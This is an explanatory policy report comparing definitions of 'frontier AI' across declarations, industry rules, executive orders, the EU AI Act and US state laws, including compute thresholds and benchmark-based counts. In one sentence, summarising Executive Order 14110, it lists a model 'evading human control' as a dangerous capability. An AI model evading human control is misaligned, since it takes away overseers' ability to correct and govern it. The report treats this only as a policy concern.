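# How "frontier AI" is defined in government declarations, industry bodies, company frameworks and statutes

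## What "frontier AI" means and why a definition matters

"Frontier AI" refers to the AI models that governments, companies and legislators single out for scrutiny as the most capable or the most dangerous. The term became common in official texts in 2023 and now appears in summit declarations, industry membership rules, company safety policies and American state law. People in industry and government mostly agree that such a class should exist, but they draw its boundary in different places.

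Two documents from the same few days in 2023 define the frontier differently. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, an October discussion paper for the coming AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, excluded AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because it cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks as the models the paper covers. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at the summit on 1 and 2 November, also includes "relevant specific narrow AI" in the frontier. A developer of protein models could conclude from the first document that the summit did not concern its products, but be unsure after reading the second.

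### Basic terms

Developers train a foundation model on broad data at large scale and can then adapt it to many tasks. The glossary in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, takes this description from a Stanford research centre. California's legislators made it a legal test in their 2025 frontier AI law, S.B. 53 (reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack). Under that law, a foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan in July 2026, repeats all three requirements.

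A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks. In practice most general-purpose models are foundation models, though "general-purpose" describes what a model can do and "foundation" how its developer built it. A narrow model performs one task or a small set of tasks, and what it learns does not automatically carry over to others. Besides AlphaFold, the UK discussion paper classed AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, as narrow. DALL·E 3 will draw almost anything a user describes, so whether it performs "one task" depends a good deal on how one defines the task.

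Most of the models at issue are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build them in two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word across millions or billions of documents, and the training process corrects its errors. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller, curated datasets to specialise it or shape its behaviour. Pre-training took the vast majority of the computation when the UK government described this process in 2023. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards a model's total computation.

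That total is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP measures an amount of work, not a speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, wrongly defines FLOPs as operations per second. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,170 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the figure in several American rules. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days.

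Training produces a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. If the developer lets anyone download and modify them, the model is open-weight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which California's governor commissioned, gives Meta's Llama 3.3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as examples of open models, and Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 as examples of closed ones. According to the report, open models benefit science, competition and privacy, but may be easier for malicious actors to misuse. Openness also complicates any definition based only on the original training run, because fine-tuning can improve a model's ability in a particular field at a tiny fraction of the cost of pre-training.

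### The definition as a filter

Nobody can enforce or obey a rule about frontier models without a way to tell which models count. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, says that when a rule's scope is unclear, some companies do more than the law requires out of caution, while others unintentionally do less and face punishment for it. A clear definition determines which models must be tested, reported or restricted.

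The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from a session at Bletchley Park, lists ten participating companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All ten built or sold general-purpose models. Google DeepMind had also made AlphaFold, but no company that worked only on biological models was on the list. The list fits the general-purpose definition of frontier AI, though other considerations may have shaped the invitations.

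*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explains that the EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-weight models from its transparency obligations unless their models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for its most heavily regulated class. The number of models covered also varies sharply with the compute threshold. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all from 2025) and around fifteen more between 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, and 10²⁶. The true number was probably higher, because Epoch can count only models whose compute outsiders can estimate.

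### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

Dates for the American state laws, the Seoul commitments and the EU AI Act follow CSIS.

- Mid-2023: leading AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that now equates frontier AI with the state of the art in general-purpose models, as the Forum's *Our mission* puts it.
- October 2023: the UK government published its discussion paper on frontier AI.
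- October 2023: President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for "dual-use foundation models"; President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- November 2023: the countries at the UK summit agreed the Bletchley Declaration.
- May 2024: AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises.
- June 2024: the EU enacted its AI Act, with duties for the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model, for short).
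- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill on "covered models".
- June 2025: the experts whom Newsom had asked for advice released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.
- September 2025: Newsom signed S.B. 53, which regulates "frontier developers".
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, whose final version uses the same criterion as California's.
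- By June 2026: Illinois approved S.B. 315, which obliges developers to undergo outside evaluation.
- June 2026: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which creates the category of "covered frontier model"; the text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- July 2026: six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records.
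- By early November 2026: Anthropic had sent members of Congress a draft federal bill of its own, which the law firm Baker Botts summarised in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
- November 2026: Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without her Republican co-author, according to a Politico report that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

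### The four choices

Whoever writes one of these definitions has to settle a reference point, a measure, a breadth and a unit.

A definition of frontier AI can be relative, comparing a model with the best existing ones, as in the UK government's phrase "today's most advanced models", or absolute, setting a fixed threshold that doesn't depend on other models. A relative definition keeps pace with the technology without amendment, but a developer can apply it only if it knows what rival models can do. An absolute definition gives the developer a number to check, but that number goes out of date. LawAI, in a separate commentary, regards this as inevitable for any threshold and concludes that drafters should make theirs easy to update.

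Drafters have mostly used compute, capability or cost to decide which models count as frontier AI. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but they can generally test capabilities only afterwards, which is too late for a rule about how to develop the model. However, compute gives little direct indication of how dangerous a model is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a more distant one, useful mainly because it is easy to measure. Cost is simple to state in a statute, but computing prices fall, so a fixed sum buys more training every year. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities, and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, so developers have to ask the government whether their models do.

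The two 2023 documents differed on whether to cover only general-purpose models or any model that meets the test. Biden's order applied its reporting duties to any model that met the test. It also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as the genetic code of organisms.

The last choice is whether to define a class of models or a class of companies. Many laws need both, because testing duties apply to models and whistleblower protections apply to employers. California defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or begins to train, a model above the compute threshold. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a "large frontier developer" must also have annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. Anthropic's proposal, in Baker Botts' summary, would cover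 developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A laboratory with no revenue but a large enough research budget could therefore fall outside California's upper category and still be covered by Anthropic's proposal. LawAI prefers compute thresholds, combined with other metrics, to developer-level thresholds, at least for now.

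| Text | Reference point | Measure | Breadth | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper, 2023 | Best existing models | Capability | General-purpose | Model |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Best existing models | Capability | General-purpose and some narrow | Model |
| Executive Order 14110, reporting rule, 2023 | Fixed line | Compute | Any, with a lower line for biological data | Model |
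| EU AI Act, 2024 | Fixed line as a presumption, plus designation by the Commission | Compute and capability | General-purpose | Model |
| California S.B. 53, 2025 | Fixed line | Compute, plus revenue for large developers | Foundation models | Model and developer |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Line at the NSA director's discretion | Cyber capability | Any | Model |

### The two kinds of error

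If a definition misses a dangerous model, that model reaches the public without the tests or safeguards the rule was meant to secure, and the rule may reassure people who ought to stay alert. When Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, he warned in a passage quoted by CSIS that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", even though smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so.

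A definition can also cover a harmless model, which costs the company money and takes up a regulator's attention. Critics of S.B. 1047 said that it would stifle innovation. The bill's drafting history shows how replacing "or" with "and" can make a definition less likely to cover harmless models but more likely to miss dangerous ones. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *or* models that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second criterion was meant to catch efficient models that reach high capability with less compute. Legislators later dropped it and required more than 10²⁶ operations *and* a training cost above $100 million, which would have exempted large models that became cheap to train as computing prices fell.

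As technology changes, a definition can become too broad and later stop working. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the American export controls of the 1990s and early 2000s, which defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed in millions of operations per second. Commercially available machines soon exceeded the threshold, and the Clinton administration revised it repeatedly to avoid harming the American computer industry. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

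The consequences of wrongly classifying a model as frontier AI depend on what the rule requires of covered models. Executive Order 14409 offers developers a voluntary arrangement under which the government may see a covered model up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners, and the order bars using that section as authority for compulsory licensing. Covering a harmless model therefore places little burden on its developer. The same mistake is more burdensome in Illinois, where outside evaluation is compulsory. Under Anthropic's draft, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only after showing a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. Because a halt requires this separate showing, the draft can define covered models fairly crudely. A model covered by mistake would face paperwork and evaluation, but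 would be banned only if somebody could show the danger.

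## Definitions relative to the best existing models

Relative definitions of frontier AI all compare a model with the most advanced existing models, but they differ in how well it must perform and which models it is compared with. The number of models that qualify on a single day in 2026 ranges from one to more than a hundred, depending on the definition.

| Text | Date | Required result | Compared with |
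|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, founding announcement | 26 July 2023 | "exceed" | "the most advanced existing models" |
| UK summit introduction and Bletchley Declaration | October and November 2023 | "match or exceed" | "today's most advanced models" |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | "match or exceed" | The most advanced models, with no date |
| Frontier Model Forum, membership rule | By September 2024 | "outperforms" | All others "widely deployed for at least 12 months" |

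### "Exceed"

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI published the earliest of these definitions when they founded the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), a copy of the joint announcement, defines frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

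Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model, since the most advanced one cannot exceed itself. It fits a model that a laboratory is still training and expects to be stronger than anything on the market. A more generous reading adds the word "other", so that each model is compared with all the rest. One existing model then qualifies, until a better one appears.

The best existing model changes often. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Under a definition relative to the best existing models, a model could easily stop counting as frontier before a two-month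 safety evaluation of it was finished.

A drafter can keep a model's status from changing later by settling it on the day the model is released. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does this for one of its calculations, where it counts a model as frontier if its index score is higher than that of every model released before it.

The Forum's founders would have struggled to meet its 2023 definition. In a table Epoch AI compiled years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 126.19, Anthropic's Claude 2, released two weeks before the announcement, scores 119.51, and Google's PaLM 2-L scores 114.72. On this measure, only OpenAI had a model that exceeded the others, although the announcement limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models "as defined by the Forum".

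### "Match or exceed"

The Bletchley Declaration and the UK government's introduction to the summit both require a frontier model to "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because a model can qualify by matching the leader, several companies can have frontier models at once. Neither text explains how close a model must come, or whether it must match its rivals at every task, which matters for a model that is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at writing software. A definition by Shevlane and colleagues from earlier in 2023, quoted in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), addresses both points. It covers models that are "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and that also differ from other models, for example in scale or design.

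The word "today's" is harder to interpret. Countries agreed the declaration on 1 and 2 November 2023, so "today's" could refer to those dates. GPT-4 was the best model available then, so the definition would permanently set the threshold at GPT-4's level. More models would meet it each year, and none would later stop qualifying. The definition would therefore be absolute in practice, despite its relative wording. The California Senate's May 2024 version of S.B. 1047 explicitly fixed the comparison to models from 2024.

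"Today's" could also refer to the day on which someone applies the definition. The UK government probably intended this reading, since its introduction to the summit announced work to identify where the frontier "currently is and where it may advance to in the future". That work would make little sense if the frontier were fixed at its November 2023 level. But the government did not include this explanation in the definition, so a court or a company's lawyer would have to look for it elsewhere.

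The definition in the Seoul commitments gives no date for the comparison. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, reproduces it as general-purpose "models or systems" that match or exceed the capabilities in the most advanced models. (The EU AI Act's "high-impact capabilities" rest on a similar comparison.) A company that signed in 2024 would therefore naturally compare its 2026 models with the best of 2026. If it trails the leader by a few months, it can argue that it has no frontier models and that the commitments do not apply to it, unless the safety framework it wrote after Seoul sets a lower line. This matters more as the list of signatories grows, because only a few companies can lead at any one time. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had gained additional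 signatories by February 2025.

The Seoul text also added "or systems". A system is a model together with the software around it, such as a web browser, a memory or a tool for running code. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends the term to agents, groups of cooperating agents and robots built on frontier models. Under its definition, whether a system counts as frontier AI depends partly on its tools, permissions and operating environment, so a developer could move an unchanged model into the class by giving it better tools.

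### The Forum's 12-month rule

The Frontier Model Forum broadly defines frontier AI as the state of the art, but it now has a separate definition for membership. The membership definition describes a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use a range of conventional performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

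The Frontier Model Forum made this change between 26 July 2023 and 8 September 2024, when an archived copy of its website already had the new rule. No entry in the Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its papers and news, announces the change. According to the website, the Forum wanted a definition broader than the current state of the art so that it could include more of the organisations able to contribute to its work.

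In the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), its executive director wrote that the forum would open to new members in 2024, and Amazon and Meta joined that May. Both had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models. The words "building toward" may have mattered, because by Epoch's index neither company had released a model that met the 12-month rule when it joined. Meta's Llama 3-70B, then a month old, scores 122.56, below GPT-4, which had been out for 14 months. The earliest Amazon model in the index, Nova Pro, came out in December 2024 and scores 123.85.

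According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, firms must not only meet the definition but also provide evidence that they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have processes for reviewing safety, and support safety research. They must also commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The Forum wrote the 12-month rule to decide which companies to admit, which is relevant to anyone considering it for a statute.

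The phrase "widely deployed" applies only to the existing models used for comparison. An unreleased model can therefore qualify as frontier, which is useful for a rule about internal testing. A model with a restricted release, however strong, does not raise the standard that other models must meet. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, before any public release. Mythos Preview could count as a frontier model immediately, but other models would not have to beat it until it had been widely deployed for a year. The date on which that year starts can also be uncertain. A table from Epoch AI dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to December 2024 and the release of the version it tested to April 2025.

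Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*, their proposal on independent audits. It covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad suite of benchmarks is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". They see the inclusion of systems as the main difference from the Forum's rule. Their definition also has no deployment condition, so an unreleased system could in principle count as the state of the art and start the one-year period.

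### A count for 1 July 2026

These wordings can all be applied to the models in Epoch's table, which lists each model's release date and its score with a 90% interval, the range in which Epoch thinks the true score probably lies. Epoch marks 23 models released by 1 July 2026 as record-setters, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Eighteen led the whole index on release, and the other five set records only among non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through a problem at length.

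| Wording, applied on 1 July 2026 | Score needed | Record-setters that qualify | All listed models that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Match or exceed today's", with "today" in November 2023 | At least 126.19 (GPT-4) | 23 | 126 |
| Forum's 12-month rule | Above 147.51 (o3-pro) | 8, plus o3-pro itself | 36, plus o3-pro itself |
| "Match or exceed" the best on the day | At least 162.48 (Claude Fable 5) | 1 | 1 |
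| "Exceed" all other models | Above 161.71 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 1 | 1 |

Some rather small models meet the November 2023 floor. Google's Gemma 3 27B scores 130.83, and its training compute, which Epoch estimates at 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is about a ninth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The floor also depends on which version of GPT-4 is used. OpenAI's June 2023 version scores 121.92, more than four points below the March version, and ten more models would meet a floor at that level.

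At the top of the table, "match or exceed" has the same result as "exceed" only because no two models have identical scores. With some tolerance, GPT-5.5 Pro could be said to match Claude Fable 5, whose score falls within GPT-5.5 Pro's interval. If overlapping intervals are enough, six models match: these two, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.8. A drafter who uses "match" should therefore state a margin.

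Even the top-ranked model can change between editions of Epoch's index. In the edition published in July 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00. In the later edition used here, Claude Fable 5 is ahead after Epoch re-estimated the scores. A regulator applying an "exceed" rule would have reached a different result depending on which edition it consulted.

Under the 12-month rule, the threshold is set by o3-pro, the highest-scoring model that was at least a year old. OpenAI released it on 10 June 2025, and eight record-setters beat it. o3-pro itself qualifies only because the rule compares a model with "other" models, so it has to beat just the next-best model of that age, o3, which scores 147.06. It does so by 0.45 points. Epoch's intervals run from 145.97 to 151.30 for o3-pro and from 145.34 to 148.51 for o3, so the margin is much smaller than the uncertainty.

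A model can stop qualifying under this rule within a year of its release. On 7 August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, its score of 150.00 became the new threshold. Of the 37 models that had qualified on 1 July, 11 no longer did. One was Claude Opus 4.5, which had been released less than nine months earlier and scored 0.03 points below the threshold.

This analysis uses one index in place of the Forum's "range" of benchmarks. The Forum doesn't name the benchmarks, weight them, or explain whether a model must win on all of them, on most, or on average. Epoch gives a single score to a model that leads on coding and trails on general knowledge, but the same model might pass or fail the Forum's rule depending on what the assessor tested. The Forum also accepts high-risk capability assessments as an alternative, so a general-purpose model with a modest index score could still qualify if it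 outperformed the older models on, say, a test of cyber capability.

Different versions of the same index can also give different scores. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that Anthropic calculated an index score of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview from its own selection of benchmarks, and warned that its figures were not directly comparable with the public ones. The paper uses a score of 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, while Epoch's table lists 149.97. Claude Opus 4.5 would have failed the 12-month rule on 1 July with the lower score, but passed with the higher one.

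### Open-weight models

Whether open-weight models count as frontier AI depends largely on which of these rules is used. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. With a lag of that size, open-weight models fall outside any definition that requires matching the current best model, but easily meet one that allows a 12-month lag.

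The July count gives the same result. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 152.02, about ten points below Claude Fable 5 and more than four above o3-pro. At least four other open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three versions of Moonshot's Kimi, also score higher than o3-pro.

How far an individual model trails depends on the measure. By the dates in Epoch's table, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had passed GLM-5.2's score seven months before GLM-5.2 came out. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates a delay of only 3.4 months on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of the top open-weight model at six to seven months as of October 2026.

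However, public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the best models than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's general estimate would give eight months, which would still leave open-weight models inside the 12-month class. Doubling the cyber estimate would give 12 to 14 months and could put them outside it, though it is unclear whether the correction applies to Epoch's cyber index. The private results may also overstate the gap if outside companies that host open-weight models run them badly.

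A drafter can also choose a different set of models to compare against. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that it can be appropriate to compare a model planned for open release with other openly released models. On 1 July 2026, this would have made GLM-5.2 a frontier model even under the strictest wording. The comparison makes sense for decisions about release because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the decision should depend on how much the new model adds to what they already have.

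### For and against a moving line

The score needed to meet the Forum's relative definition rose from 126.19 in May 2024, when Amazon and Meta joined, to 147.51 in July 2026, without any amendment to the rule. A statute that had fixed the 2024 score would now cover dozens of models that nobody regards as advanced. Brundage and colleagues add that a time-based line keeps attention on what systems can do. Input measures such as pre-training compute have become less informative as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and on extra computation when the model runs.

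They also concede that proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Under "match or exceed", a developer that starts training in January cannot know what its rivals will release by June, so it cannot know whether its model will count and may have to guess whether to set up the required tests and security. This is a serious defect in a binding rule, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) concluded that such rules would need a much more precise definition than the descriptive ones then in use.

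The 12-month rule removes much of that uncertainty. On 1 July 2026, a developer could work out the score it would have to beat on 1 July 2027, because only models widely deployed by 1 July 2026 would be old enough to count. If Claude Fable 5 met that condition, the score to beat would be 162.48, subject to Epoch's later revisions. The developer still would not know how well its own model would perform. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* takes another approach in one of its tests, comparing a model only with earlier models from the same company. The company then has all the information it needs, but a weak developer's best model also counts as frontier.

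A time-based rule also depends on the speed of progress. Brundage and colleagues point out that a slowdown in capability scores would leave very few systems in scope, while faster progress would bring in many more. The top index score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and the 12-month bar on 1 July 2026 was about 15 points below the top. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. If the bar had been 6 points below the top, six models would have cleared it instead of 36, even though those six would have been no more or less capable than they are now.

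The deeper objection is that a model does not become less dangerous when its rivals improve. In the same example, OpenAI's o3 met the 12-month rule until 10 June 2026. On that day o3-pro became a year old, and o3 had to beat it instead of o4-mini. A person who could have misused o3 on 9 June could have misused it in the same way the next day. If o3 had been an open-weight model, OpenAI could not have withdrawn it.

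Defenders of a relative definition can reply that an older model adds little risk once better ones are available, since anyone looking for help with an attack would use the better ones. Defences may also improve. *Frontier AI Regulation* predicts that the set of frontier models will change partly because society will learn to protect itself and understand the risks better. That would justify ending scrutiny of a model after checking the defences, but a relative definition ends it automatically once better models appear.

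*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how total risk can rise unnoticed when models are judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to some baseline. Many AI organisations judge models this way, and European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If the baseline moves up with every release, each new model can look only slightly riskier than the last while the total keeps growing. The paper's argument concerns risk assessment, but it also applies to definitions if the duty to monitor or secure a model ends when the model no longer counts as frontier.

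A definition can raise the threshold for new models without dropping old ones by continuing to cover every model that once qualified. The list of covered models would then only get longer. GPT-4 would still be on it, although GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had overtaken it on Epoch's index by July 2024.

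## Definitions by training compute

A compute threshold lets a developer know before training whether its next model will count as frontier AI, because the developer decides how much computation to use and can compare the total with a fixed number. Under a relative definition, the developer cannot know this in advance. American legislators have mostly set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union has set it at 10²⁵ FLOP.

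### Why legislators chose compute

Training compute is an easily measured number, but it is useful in a definition only if it is related to what a model can do. Scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found across many training runs, provide that link. As developers use more compute, a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) falls fairly predictably. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. A more capable model is more useful to an attacker. More people also come to rely on it, so a failure does more damage.

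Compute also has practical advantages. A cloud provider can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design. The cost of compute rises roughly in proportion to the amount used, so a high threshold spares small companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure, so a rule needs only one threshold.

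### Calculating a model's training compute

The guidelines give an approximation for dense language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four.

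Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. The formula yields 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same total that Meta reports.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters are used in the computation for each token, so P is 37 billion.

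| Model | P | D | 6 × P × D | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times the threshold | 38% of the threshold |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion (active) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% of the threshold | 3% of the threshold |
| DeepSeek-V3, calculated wrongly | 671 billion (total) | 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 6 times the threshold | 60% of the threshold |

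The mistake in the last row is easy to make because the guidelines define P as the total number of parameters. That definition works for the dense models they were written for, but not for DeepSeek-V3. The formula also leaves out the extra compute that long inputs require, which is negligible for most large models.

A developer can instead estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached (utilisation). In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used H100 chips for a total of 370,000 hours. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is roughly 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, it would be 30% lower. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends that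 developers report estimates from both methods, since a large difference would suggest a mistake or a false declaration.

The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that the provider believes to be accurate to within 30%. This tolerance matters only for models near the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. For example, a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and crossed the threshold.

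Drafters also have to decide which computation to count. The AI Act refers to cumulative compute, which the European Commission generally takes to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. Fine-tuning counts, and so does generating synthetic data (training text written by another model), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and training a separate model used only to score the main model's answers.

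New York's law, like California's, counts compute used for later modifications, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Neither law has an equivalent of the Commission's detailed list. A developer that uses a lot of compute to generate synthetic data could therefore reach a higher total under the EU rules than under California's for the same model.

### The thresholds in law

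| Text | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" | In force |
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | More than 10²³ FLOP, and certain kinds of output | Indicates a general-purpose model | In use, not binding |
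| California S.B. 53, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Frontier model | Signed |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Same as California | Frontier model | Signed |
| Illinois S.B. 315, 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Covered by the law | Approved |

President Biden's order used compute as a temporary substitute for a definition by capability. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and apply across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health and safety.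 The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. The definition covered such models even if their developers added safeguards against misuse.

A company would have struggled to apply this definition to a model it had not yet built, so the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This interim rule dropped the definition's other conditions, so whether a company had to report did not depend on whether the model was dangerous.

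The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, and California copied this wording. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, which almost all training uses today. Heim and Koessler point out that this could change, and they prefer the neutral word "operations". A new statute can allow for such a change by naming both kinds.

President Trump revoked the order, but according to CSIS, most state bills still use its 10²⁶ threshold as their reference point. California's law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's version, as Gluck notes, also requires a connection to New York State and exempts academic research at universities. CSIS describes the $500 million revenue test as a second condition for coverage, but in Gluck's comparison it only separates large frontier developers from the rest, and a company with less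 revenue must still publish a transparency report on its frontier model.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes these as the most advanced models "at that point in time", and the later guidelines confirm that the Commission has no fixed level of capability in mind. But the Act does set a fixed compute threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

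Providers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring their compute use. A provider can contest the presumption by using actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe.

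This procedure matters more as frontier models advance. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP was among the largest in the world in 2023, but a new model of that size would probably trail the leading models today. Its developer would have a good case for an exemption, though the law would presume that the model did not qualify until the developer made that case.

A model below the threshold can also be a systemic-risk model, either because it matches the most advanced models or because the Commission designates it. However, the guidelines tie the duty to notify to compute figures, so a very efficient model could meet the legal definition without its developer having to tell anyone.

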